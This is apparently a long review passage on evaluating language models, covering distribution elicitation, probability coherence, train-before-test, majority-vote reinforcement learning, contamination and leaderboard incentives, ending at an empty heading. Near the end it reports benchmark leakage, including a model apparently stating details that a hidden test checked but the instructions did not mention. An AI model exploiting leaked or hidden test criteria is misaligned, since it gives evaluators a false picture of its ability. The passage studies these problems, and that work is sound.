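An evaluator can have the model write the probabilities, can collect many single answers and count them, or can read the probabilities the model assigns internally to the possible answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared all three on survey questions. One question asks whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable (A), morally unacceptable (B), not a moral issue (C) or dependent on the situation (D). The first row below gives the British answers, and the model's answers are invented.

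| | A | B | C | D | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British respondents | 39% | 9% | 47% | 5% | |
| Written shares | 45% | 15% | 35% | 5% | 0.12 |
| 30 sampled letters | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Token probabilities | 90% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 0.51 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.36 |

To get written shares, the evaluator asks the model what percentage of British people would choose each option, and the model replies with a short JSON object. Samples can come from separate runs in which the model gives one letter each time, or from a single reply containing a string of letters. This study used a single reply of 30 letters, which here contained 18 As, 3 Bs and 9 Cs. To get token probabilities, the evaluator reads how likely the model is to write each letter next, as in letter scoring on MMLU.

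The error is the total variation distance:

error = ½ Σₖ |yₖ − ŷₖ|

where yₖ is the true share for option k and ŷₖ is the model's. For the written shares it is ½(0.06 + 0.06 + 0.12 + 0) = 0.12, which means that 12 percent of the respondents would have to change their answer to make the two distributions match. Unlike the ranked probability score used for household histograms, this measure ignores the order of the options.

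### How much the route changes the score

Meister and colleagues first asked the model to flip a biased coin. The prompt stated the probability of heads, so the model could not lack knowledge of the odds. The probabilities it assigned to the tokens "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds, but the probabilities it wrote out and its strings of 30 flips were close to them.

They then tested five models on American political opinions, values in different countries, and interest in reading particular books. The models had to answer as a given group would, such as Democrats or the people of Japan. Anthropic does not release token probabilities for its Claude models. The average errors were as follows (lower is better).

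| Model | Written shares | 30 letters | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363. GPT-4's token probabilities did worse than that, which on its own would suggest that it knew nothing about public opinion, yet its written shares were among the best. The ranking of models also depends on how their answers are obtained. Opus comes first when it writes shares and fourth when it writes letters, while GPT-4 does worse than GPT-3.5 on token probabilities and better on both other measures.

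The token probabilities did badly mainly because they were concentrated on one or two options. Temperature scaling can flatten them by replacing each probability p with p^(1/τ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With τ = 3, the invented 90, 1, 8 and 1 percent become roughly 53, 12, 24 and 12, and the error falls from 0.51 to 0.23. On the real data, this reduced GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, so its token probabilities held useful information in an exaggerated form. Llama's hardly improved. Meister and colleagues chose τ using the true answers, which makes the method look better than it should. But they used one value for each combination of dataset and prompt type, and a single number can't supply people's views on a particular topic such as alcohol.

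When the models wrote 30 letters instead of shares, their error rose by between 9 percent (GPT-3.5) and 44 percent (Opus). Meister and colleagues call this the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Some of it may be sampling noise, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution have an average error of 0.115. But sampling noise can't explain why the error rose so much more for Opus than for GPT-3.5.

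Part of the difficulty is producing the requested format at all. Llama 2 70B followed the instructions 97 percent of the time when asked to write shares and 3 percent of the time when asked for a string of letters. Llama 3 8B followed them 40 and 45 percent of the time, respectively. Meister and colleagues left these models out of the main comparison, so the errors reported there come from models that could already produce both formats.

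The right way to get a distribution from a model depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Having the model write the share of a group that would choose each answer measures how well it can describe the group's opinions. Many earlier studies used token probabilities to find out whose opinions a model itself tends to express. This is a different question, because a model can describe British views accurately without expressing them as its own. For researchers who need good samples of simulated respondents, Meister and colleagues suggest having the model write the shares and an ordinary program draw randomly from them.

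Written shares can miss many options when the list is long. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models how travellers leaving a given airport would divide among 300 destinations. For Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B gave a non-zero probability to only 19 airports in its first reply, and 20 repetitions brought the total to 32. A model may well know that a few people fly to the other airports but not write out all 300 numbers.

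### Evidence on practice

A direct test of practice would score a model's histograms on one subject, train the model to fill in histograms on an unrelated subject, and then repeat the original questions. A literature search in December 2026 found no such study. The nearest evidence comes from studies that correct the model's output afterwards or put example distributions in the prompt.

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, took the first approach with 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys. They obtained distributions by asking models to write the share for each option, to give a single answer five times, or to give a single answer to each of five paraphrases. They then fitted a regression that turns the model's share for an option into a better estimate of the human share. For example, a model share of 60 percent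 paired with a survey share of 25 percent is one training example. The regression adjusts each share on new questions, and a final step makes the shares add up to 100 percent.

The scores below are averages across the five main models, using prompts that don't describe a demographic group. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and near misses on an ordered scale lose fewer points than distant ones.

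| Route | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Five paraphrases | 64.1 | 84.6 |
| Five repeated answers | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Written shares | 80.1 | 85.1 |

Across all models and settings, the correction added 16.3 points on average, and one to ten human distributions were enough to fit it. It also removed nearly all of the 16-point difference between routes. The regression adjusts numbers the model has already produced, so the model gets no practice.

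The regression's only input is a share, without the question, so it can't supply knowledge about vaccines or religion. It can correct a habit of giving extreme shares, which is closer to a fault of format. But it also learns that survey answers in general tend to be spread out, and a correction that flattened everything would score quite well on that alone. This seems to have happened on the World Values Survey, where 9 of the 15 combinations of model and route ended with exactly the same score, 80.3, after starting anywhere from 46.5 to 75.3. We would expect identical scores if the regression had stopped using the model's figures and returned the same shares each time, in which case the improvement would not be evidence of what the model knew.

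Putting example distributions in the prompt is a more familiar kind of practice. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) showed models five survey questions with made-up shares for each answer and told them that these were "only to give you an example of formatting". In one example, 35 percent of people do not trust their own acquaintances at all. In another condition, the five examples used real shares from the country being studied. Both conditions asked the model to answer as a person from that country, so they differed mainly in whether the examples gave real information about it.

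For China, using real instead of made-up shares in the examples raised the average score of eight models from 0.836 to 0.860, where 1 is a perfect match. For Germany, the average fell from 0.861 to 0.858. The example questions differed slightly between the two conditions, so small differences are hard to interpret. Every condition in this comparison had examples, so it can't show how much the made-up ones helped by teaching the format. The models also may not have ignored the content of the made-up examples when told to.

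Meister and colleagues also gave models the real shares for the same group's answers to five related questions. On American political opinions, this cut the error of Opus's written shares from 0.238 to 0.146, while GPT-4's barely changed (0.181 to 0.179). The gain seems to come from information about the group rather than practice with the format. Without the examples, simulated Democrats were "very likely" to read a given book 25 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for real Democrats. The examples shrank that gap, which practice at writing JSON would not be expected to do. Crowd workers also guessed better after seeing such examples, though they presumably had no trouble typing percentages.

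Examples may add nothing when the format is as simple as a single percentage. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no forecasting questions with four models from 2024. The few-shot prompt made the Brier score worse by 0.007, which was not statistically significant.

### Probabilities that should fit together

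Some tests of a distribution can be run without knowing the true answer. If a model gives a 40 percent chance to one range of outcomes and 38 percent to the next, it should give 78 percent to the two combined. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how far 15 models break such rules. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities contradict each other.

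The models saw 60 days of a stock's returns and had to forecast the next day's. The possible returns fell into four bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Those bins can be combined into 14 events, such as "below −1" or "between −1 and 1", and the models gave a probability for each in a separate session. The measure of incoherence is the profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

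profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens under outcome j and 0 if not. In one case a model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The bettor buys a third of a unit of each narrow event and sells a third of a unit of the wide one. The payouts cancel under every outcome, and the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 ≈ 0.011. To make the three probabilities consistent, at least one must change by this same amount, and none has to change by more.

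The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, whose probabilities would have had to change by up to about 20 percentage points to be coherent. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one reply, and the incoherence fell to about what rounding would produce. In both versions the model had to write numbers between 0 and 1 in JSON, so trouble with the notation can't explain the contradictions between separate answers. Random variation also explains little, because 95 percent of the answers were identical on all five repetitions. Incoherence rose when the person asking made an irrelevant remark, whether about a gut feeling of "around 70%" or about having had coffee.

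A histogram that sums to 100 percent is weak evidence of a well-formed belief. A model that can see its other answers can make them add up by arithmetic, so coherent answers to the grouped question don't establish that the model has a single underlying forecast. Coherent forecasts can also be unreasonable, since a forecaster who is certain of an absurd outcome is perfectly coherent. The grouping experiment also covered only one model, which was already the most coherent of the 15.

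Repeating the question is another check that doesn't require knowing the true answer. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the most likely destinations stabilized after a few repetitions, but different models settled on different ones, so at most one of these stable distributions can be right. Llama models of different sizes agreed on the five most likely destinations in fewer than 13 percent of cases, and changing the model shifted the distribution more than rewording the prompt did.

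Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested whether probabilities respond sensibly to new evidence. Suppose the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, so it has probably rained. News of a water festival nearby should lower that probability. Jhang used 240 pairs of statements, each with one piece of news that human annotators had marked as strengthening the conclusion and one they had marked as weakening it. The average movement in the right direction is

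movement = ½ (probability after strengthening news − probability after weakening news)

The models gave either a single probability or five estimates with weights that add up to 1, which Jhang combined into a weighted mean. In all 15 combinations of model and setup, the five-estimate format reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale, by 7 to 39 percentage points. It also usually made the models' answers move less in response to the news. The effect ranged from 13.7 points less movement to 0.5 points more, when the movement itself was between 16 and 29 points.

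Averaging probably accounts for some of that loss. If a model moves from 50 percent to estimates of 60, 70, 80, 85 and 90, weighted 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the estimate with the most weight is 80, the weighted mean is 78 and the plain mean is 77. Jhang found the same order in 14 of the 15 cases, with the most movement in the estimate with the most weight and the least in the plain mean. The instructions can also force a model to spread its estimates. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses one prompt that requires five distinct estimates and another that lets them repeat. Under the first, a model that is sure of 100 percent must also give four lower estimates.

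The annotators recorded only the direction in which each piece of news should move the probability, so the data can't show whether the larger or the smaller movements were more accurate, and Jhang makes no claim about that. The experiment also can't show that fewer answers of 0 and 100 mean better probabilities, though they might look like better use of the scale.

### Bins, quantiles and a mean with a spread

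A model can write a distribution over a quantity in several forms. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them on statistics that are unlikely to appear in any training text, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. In all three, the model first chose a family of curves. It then gave the curve's parameters, five quantiles (the values that the truth has a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent chance of falling below), or a mean and a standard deviation.

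The choice between quantiles, a mean and parameters made no important difference to accuracy or calibration for either o4-mini or GPT-4o, whereas route had large effects on survey questions. But these prompts included a lot of help. The quantile and mean versions each came with three solved examples, and the parameter version came with a long warning about a common mistake with the lognormal curve, which takes its parameters on a logarithmic scale. To give a median of 30 dollars, a model must write ln 30 ≈ 3.4. Writing 30 gives a median of about 10 trillion dollars. Without the warning, the parameter version might have done much worse, and the gap would have measured familiarity with the lognormal curve.

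Llama 3.1 8B misread the units even with help in the prompt. Its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models', and Renda and colleagues dropped it from the main analysis. Because of the unit errors, its answers show little about how well it could estimate salaries or blood test results.

Renda and colleagues did not test bins, and the December 2026 search found no study that compared bins with quantiles for language models. The comparison would matter most for weak models like that one. Bins show the units and a plausible range, the same guidance that the household survey's inflation histogram gives newcomers. A model that confuses dollars with millions of dollars could give badly wrong quantiles and still put its probability in a sensible bin. It would then score higher with bins than with quantiles without knowing any more about the subject.

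## Giving every model the same training before the test

The study of 56 models compared older and newer models on two benchmarks after giving every model the same practice, a method called train-before-test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method to 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* and asked whether equal practice makes the benchmarks' model rankings agree.

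### 61 models on 24 benchmarks

The 61 open models came from six families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia, and ranged from 70 million to about 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks cover language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine, and most are multiple-choice.

Zhang and colleagues first tested each model as released. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy for each benchmark on that benchmark's training questions, which are distinct from its test questions. Each copy trained on up to 50,000 questions, going through them five times. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that scored best on separate validation questions, so that a badly chosen learning rate would not lower a model's score. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

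To compare two benchmarks, they ranked the models on each and calculated Kendall's τ (tau):

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Of the six pairs of models, four are in the same order in both rankings and two (A and B, C and D) are reversed, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

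Across the 276 pairs of benchmarks, the average τ rose from 0.52 for the models as released to 0.76 after training, and τ rose for all but two pairs. When there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. On average, two benchmarks therefore ordered roughly 24 percent of model pairs differently before training and 12 percent after.

The two mathematics benchmarks give the clearest sign that answer formats caused some of the disagreement. MathQA is multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires a written solution. For models as released, τ between the two was 0.55, lower than the average between mathematics and common-sense benchmarks (0.64). After training, it rose to 0.84, higher than the average within or between any other subjects.

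Zhang and colleagues also tried a lighter kind of practice, putting five solved examples in the prompt, which raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.61. Five examples can show a model the format but can teach it little medicine or physics. So, as a rough estimate, a little over a third of the improvement (0.09 of 0.24) could come from learning the format and the task instructions. The rest could come from further skill with the format, knowledge of the subject, or both.

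The choice of benchmarks somewhat favoured the method, because Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, did not improve with fine-tuning.

### One number per model

The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component in a principal component analysis is the single number per model that best reproduces this table, allowing each benchmark to depend on that number to a different degree. It explained 70 percent of the variance in scores for the models as released and 86 percent after training. Among Qwen models alone, the figure rose from 74 to 93 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor dominates what models can achieve after training, and that some of the apparent variety in their strengths came from uneven exposure to particular tasks.

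A dominant factor also appears without equal training. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explains 90 percent of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. These shares depend on which models and benchmarks are included, so 86 percent means little by itself. The rise from 70 to 86 percent is more informative because the models and benchmarks stayed the same.

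*One Capability or Many?* (2026) recommends factor analysis over principal components for questions about validity. A principal component includes noise from individual benchmarks as well as the ability they share, while factor analysis counts only the shared ability.

Much of the common factor is probably the size of the model and the amount of its training. Zhang and colleagues found that the first component rises with training compute. In an earlier study of 29 models, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. When some models are 200 times the size of others, most sensible tests should put them in roughly the same order. Agreement is much lower among models of similar size:

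| Models compared | Average τ, as released | Average τ, after training |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A company whose hardware can run a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters has to choose among models of that size. Two benchmarks put about 60 percent of pairs of these models in the same order before training and 64 percent after it, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise, since models of equal size often have similar scores and chance can then decide their order. But a company could not safely choose one of these models by its rank on a single unrelated benchmark, even after equal training.

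### Whether agreement shows validity

Benchmarks can agree on a ranking that is wrong, so the argument for train-before-test also needs evidence from outside the benchmarks. The eight Pythia models provide some. They were trained on the same amount of text and differ mainly in size, so the larger ones should be better. Benchmarks hardly agreed on how to rank the models as released (0.25) but agreed closely after the added training (0.88), which suggests that this training removed noise or format problems that had hidden a real difference.

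Zhang and colleagues offer a second check based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They measured it on Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and online questions from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Base models' perplexity before fine-tuning predicted their benchmark rankings afterward, with an average τ of 0.78, so fine-tuning can't have created that order. However, larger models also tend to have lower perplexity, so this check mostly confirms the differences due to size. Perplexity was a much weaker predictor for models trained to follow instructions (0.51).

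Training may also make benchmarks agree by changing what they measure. After practice on up to 50,000 questions, every test becomes partly a test of how well a model learns from examples. If models that learn well in one subject also learn well in others, rankings will agree even if the models started with different strengths. The results by subject partly support this. After training, language-understanding benchmarks agreed with each other (0.75) no better than they agreed with question-answering benchmarks (0.76). Mathematics benchmarks stayed more distinct, agreeing with each other at 0.84 and with benchmarks in the other subjects at 0.66 to 0.77.

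There is also direct evidence that fine-tuning can hide a real difference between models. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Before fine-tuning, larger models did better both on the experiments in the training collection and on experiments not used in training. After fine-tuning, their advantage nearly disappeared on the training collection (0.014 and 0.026 on the study's scale) but largely remained on the unseen experiments (0.104 and 0.172). An evaluator who saw only the training-collection results would have thought that size no longer mattered. The advantage may have shrunk there because of a ceiling in the data or a limit of the training method, and the results don't distinguish between these causes. Either way, a gap that closes after training does not prove that the original gap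 was an artifact.

### Potential and readiness for use

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's potential, meaning how well it does after a standard amount of preparation, from its readiness for use as released. On their public leaderboard, LM-Harmony, they compare this to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for a test and a stronger one who came underprepared. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model on their own data wants the stronger student, but if they use that model unchanged, its lack of preparation will limit how well it does.

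In the 2025 version of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang and colleagues recommended making train-before-test a default component of benchmarking, but the 2026 version presents it more modestly, as a complement to direct evaluation.

A fine-tuned copy of a model can behave differently from the original outside the test. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on questions drawn from American health surveys. The tuned version was better at lettered questions of the kind it had trained on, but worse on two general benchmarks, especially GSM8K. The two versions differ in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate which part of the training caused the decline. A score after training therefore shows how good a model can become at one task, but is weak evidence of how the copy would do on others.

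### Practice without a training set

Zhang and colleagues could use only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training questions. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and some official training sets match the test poorly. MMLU's training set, for example, consists largely of reading-comprehension questions. Wang and Heckel therefore developed a method that needs little more than the test itself. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

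In the first step, the model practises on a single question with a known answer. For MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, they chose one at the easiest level. The model writes 32 responses, and each correct one earns a reward of 1. The algorithm, GRPO, then compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 8 of the 32 responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and an incorrect one about −0.6. This step is meant to teach the model what an acceptable answer looks like.

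In the second step, the model practises on the test questions without seeing their answers. It again writes 32 responses to each question, and the training treats the most common answer as correct. If 18 responses end in 31, 9 in 41 and 5 in other numbers, the 18 earn the reward even if 31 is wrong. In the MATH500 experiment, this step lasted 300 rounds of four questions, so the model met each question two or three times.

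After every model received the same training, the correlation between models' results on GSM8K and MathQA, the pair of mathematics tests with the largest format effect above, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. A model practising on a single MathQA example could earn its reward by always choosing the letter that was correct in that example, so Wang and Heckel showed it the same question several times with the options in different positions.

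### A 27-point lead that almost disappeared

Many research groups have fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and reported large gains in reasoning. In their papers, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27.07 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel put every model through both steps, the difference almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. Results were similar for a smaller base model and across four sets of problems.

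Only a version from DeepSeek kept its lead. Its developers had used distillation, training it on responses written by a stronger model. Distillation can teach a model new methods, whereas rewarding a model's own correct responses mostly reinforces what it can already do.

One pair of Llama models shows where the narrowing came from:

| Model | MATH500, as reported | MATH500, after both steps | OlympiadBench, as reported | OlympiadBench, after both steps |
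|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6% | 40.5% | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuned (Oat-Zero) | 50.0% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Lead | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

A model that scores 0.6 percent and then 40.5 percent after so little training must already have been able to do most of the required mathematics. Its first score was probably low because the scoring program could not find its answers or the model did not finish them. But the fine-tuned model's score fell by almost 4 points. The "as reported" figures come from the original papers, which may have used different prompts and settings from Wang and Heckel's, so some of the change may not come from practice.

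Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their results support a weaker claim, that a base model can reach much the same level without a large set of solved problems. Their conclusion is harder to establish because most of the fine-tuned models had learned from rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, and the training before the test is a shorter course of nearly the same kind. Giving that training to both the base and fine-tuned models should close the gap whether it teaches format or reasoning.

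An experiment that tested each step separately suggests that learning the format explains only part of the gain. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500, the second step alone helped more than the first step alone. One solved problem should be enough to teach a model to put its final answer in a box, so the further gain must come from something else.

### What a majority vote can teach

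Greater consistency is a likely source of that gain. According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), majority votes and similar rewards based on the model's own answers all make it favour the answers it already tends to give. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly 70, 60 and 30 percent of the time, and gives the same wrong answer to each question the rest of the time. Its average score is 53 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will get the first two questions right and the third wrong, and its score will rise to 67 percent without it learning any mathematics or a new format. Models that have already had reinforcement learning have less to gain from greater consistency, which would also help to close the gap.

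Whether consistency counts as part of the ability being tested depends on the purpose of the test. A user who asks a question once is better off with the consistent model, so the fine-tuned versions' original lead was a real advantage for that user. But a researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning taught new methods of reasoning has good reason to remove that advantage.

In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) found that majority-vote training raised scores by an average of 20.4 points across seven base models and five benchmarks. Their own method, which can also reward a well-supported minority answer, raised them by 21.7 points.

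A vote cannot correct a model that usually gets a question wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. Let m be the number of responses, and let the chance that each one is right be ½ + γ or more. Then

chance that the majority is wrong ≤ exp(−2mγ²)

With 32 responses, each with a 70 percent chance of being right (γ = 0.2), the majority is wrong at most 8 percent of the time. If each has only a 30 percent chance, the same formula implies that the majority is wrong at least 92 percent of the time, and collecting more responses makes a wrong majority more likely. Training then strengthens the mistake, a danger that *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes. The method therefore tends to widen the gap between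 models that are usually right and models that are usually wrong, rather than putting them on an equal footing.

### Diagnosis from hospital records

Wang and Heckel also tried the method on a medical benchmark that has no training set. Each case contains a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports, and the model has to identify which of four illnesses the patient has. Here the first step used four labelled cases, one for each illness.

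Accuracy rose from 21.9 to 42.3 percent for Gemma-3-1B, a small base model, and from 69.4 to 86 percent for MedGemma-3-4B, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters reached about the same accuracy as a group of human doctors.

The score is the average of the accuracies on the four illnesses, so a model that named the same illness every time would get 25 percent. Gemma's first score was below that, which suggests that many of its replies lacked what the scoring program looked for, the exact name of an illness inside a box. Some of the improvement may therefore come from formatting answers correctly, and reading the untrained model's replies could show how much. But formatting alone can't easily explain the later score of 42.3 percent, since correctly formatted guesses would get only 25 percent. Either the model already had some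 diagnostic skill that the format had hidden, or it learned some from the practice.

The models had practised on the same cases that made up the test, and the doctors presumably had not. The comparison therefore favours the models, unlike the early grammar tests, which favoured people.

These cases also show why the first step is necessary. When Wang and Heckel skipped it with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model answered "appendicitis" in 99.93 percent of its responses and scored 25.0 percent. Majority voting rewards agreement among answers, so a model can earn full reward by always giving the same one. Training on labelled cases first makes the majority answer more likely to be right. An evaluator who saw only the final 25 percent might conclude that the model had no medical ability to begin with, when the training had destroyed whatever ability it had. Evaluators who use the method should check how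 often the model gives each answer as well as its accuracy.

### Training on the test questions

Practising on the test's own questions could be a form of contamination, because even without seeing the correct answers, a model could adapt to those particular questions. To check, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 at random into two halves of 250 problems. They trained a range of small Qwen and Llama models on one half and tested them on both. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated, and scores on the unseen half were only slightly lower.

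This is good evidence that the models did not adapt to individual questions. It does not show that they learned only the format, because improved mathematical ability would also carry over to the other half. It also does not rule out earlier contamination, which would help equally on both halves.

Earlier contamination is a particular concern with Qwen2.5. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) cites experiments in which even random rewards raised these models' mathematics scores, although such methods did not carry over to Llama or OLMo. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the training may have prompted the models to recall problems they had already seen. The Llama pair in the table above showed the same narrowing as the Qwen models, so memorised problems are unlikely to explain the whole result.

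Equal training can't remove contamination in general. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the training data of base models. It also describes signs of a problem in fully trained models, such as a musical harmony task in which Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated four vocal ranges that a hidden test checked but the instructions did not mention. A model with this advantage would keep it after any amount of shared practice.

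### Choice of training data and cost

In ordinary fine-tuning, the evaluator chooses the training data, and that choice can affect scores more than the differences between models do. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of solved reasoning problems. The model's accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16 points depending on the collection. With their own method, which uses a single example, changing that example changed the result by less than 1 point.

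The comparison is a little unfair, because four collections from different sources differ far more than three random draws from one benchmark. The 16-point spread is still a reason for caution. Fine-tuning every model on one collection treats them equally in a formal sense, but the collection may suit some models better than others. The risk is smaller when a benchmark has its own training set, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

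Wang and Heckel timed the evaluation of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on GSM8K. Direct evaluation took 19 minutes. Their method took 126 minutes, 6.6 times as long, and its second step took 92 of those minutes. Ordinary fine-tuning took about ten hours before the test could begin, 32 times as long as direct evaluation. It used two large collections of mathematics problems, and a smaller set would have taken less time. Evaluators also have to repeat the training for every model on every benchmark.

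Zhang and colleagues argue that running fewer benchmarks partly offsets the extra training, because some benchmarks become unnecessary when rankings carry over from one to another. This holds when the models vary widely in size. Rankings of similarly sized models still differ a good deal between benchmarks, so an evaluator would need about as many tests as before to compare them.

Majority voting also limits the kinds of answer a test can use. Wang and Heckel note that it does not suit computer code, since two correct programs can look quite different, so agreement is a poor measure of correctness. Histogram forecasts would have the same problem, because two sensible histograms will rarely match in every bin.

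### What developers gain by preparing for a test

If a high rank brings users and attention, developers have a reason to prepare their models for the test itself. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analysed this as a game. The benchmark's designer moves first and announces how much training, Δ, every model will receive before the test. Each developer then chooses an amount of extra preparation, e. A model with ability θ scores v(θ, Δ + e), and its developer ends up with

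payoff = reward for the model's rank − cost of e

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that first place adds 100 more to a developer's payoff than second place, each training step subtracts 1, and the developer in second place needs 18 steps to overtake. Overtaking would raise its payoff by 82. If the leader responds with enough training to put first place out of reach, the rival does best to stop. But once the rival has stopped, the leader would do better to stop too, which makes overtaking worthwhile again, so no pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

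In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen and colleagues prove that if an equilibrium exists, nobody does extra preparation and the models rank in order of ability. An equilibrium exists exactly when, for every two neighbours on the leaderboard, the higher place is worth no more than the effort of overtaking. In the abstract, they state more broadly that current benchmarks have no equilibrium. The theorem supports this only when some pair of models is close enough, or some step in rank valuable enough, to make overtaking worth the effort. In a plain-language summary of the paper, they write more cautiously that standard evaluation "can create unstable incentives".

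Shared training helps because preparation has diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues fitted this curve to Qwen2.5 models of several sizes:

log odds of the rescaled score = α + β·log(1 + steps of training)

If a developer secretly gives a model 1,000 steps of practice, its advantage over an otherwise identical model with no practice is β·log(1,001), or about 6.9β. If the evaluator then gives both models 3,000 steps, the advantage shrinks to β·log(4,001/3,001), or about 0.29β. If the developer had given 100,000 steps, an advantage of about 3.5β would remain after the same 3,000 steps, so the evaluator's training has to be substantial compared with the developer's.

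The same curve means that a model needs many more extra steps to overtake another after shared training. Without shared training, 18 extra steps were enough to change the order of two models on Winogrande, a test of common sense. After 3,000 shared steps, it would take an estimated 384,668. That many steps would require over three million training questions, so the estimate comes from extending the fitted curves rather than from an experiment, but even a far smaller number would deter most developers. Another calculation assumed that a higher place was worth 1,000 steps of effort, and found that roughly four shared steps were enough to remove the incentive to train further for the hardest pair.

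The theory depends on several assumptions about models and developers:

- At equal preparation, the abler model always scores higher.
- Extra preparation helps less and less, and scores level off.
- The extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one never shrinks as the target score rises.
- The cost of preparation rises at least in proportion to its amount.

Developers must also know how good their rivals' models are, and the proofs ignore random variation in scores. Measurements on nine benchmarks mostly fitted the assumptions about scores, but they covered only one family of models and used size as the measure of ability.

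The theory depends mostly on its assumption about equal preparation. That assumption makes the ranking of models by ability the same as their ranking after equal training, so the theory can't be used to test whether that ranking is right. If one model is better with little practice and another is better with a lot, ability in this sense is not a single number, and the evaluator has to decide how much practice matches the intended use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shared training may make it harder to distinguish how well a model generalises from how well it adapts.

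### Models that outsiders cannot train

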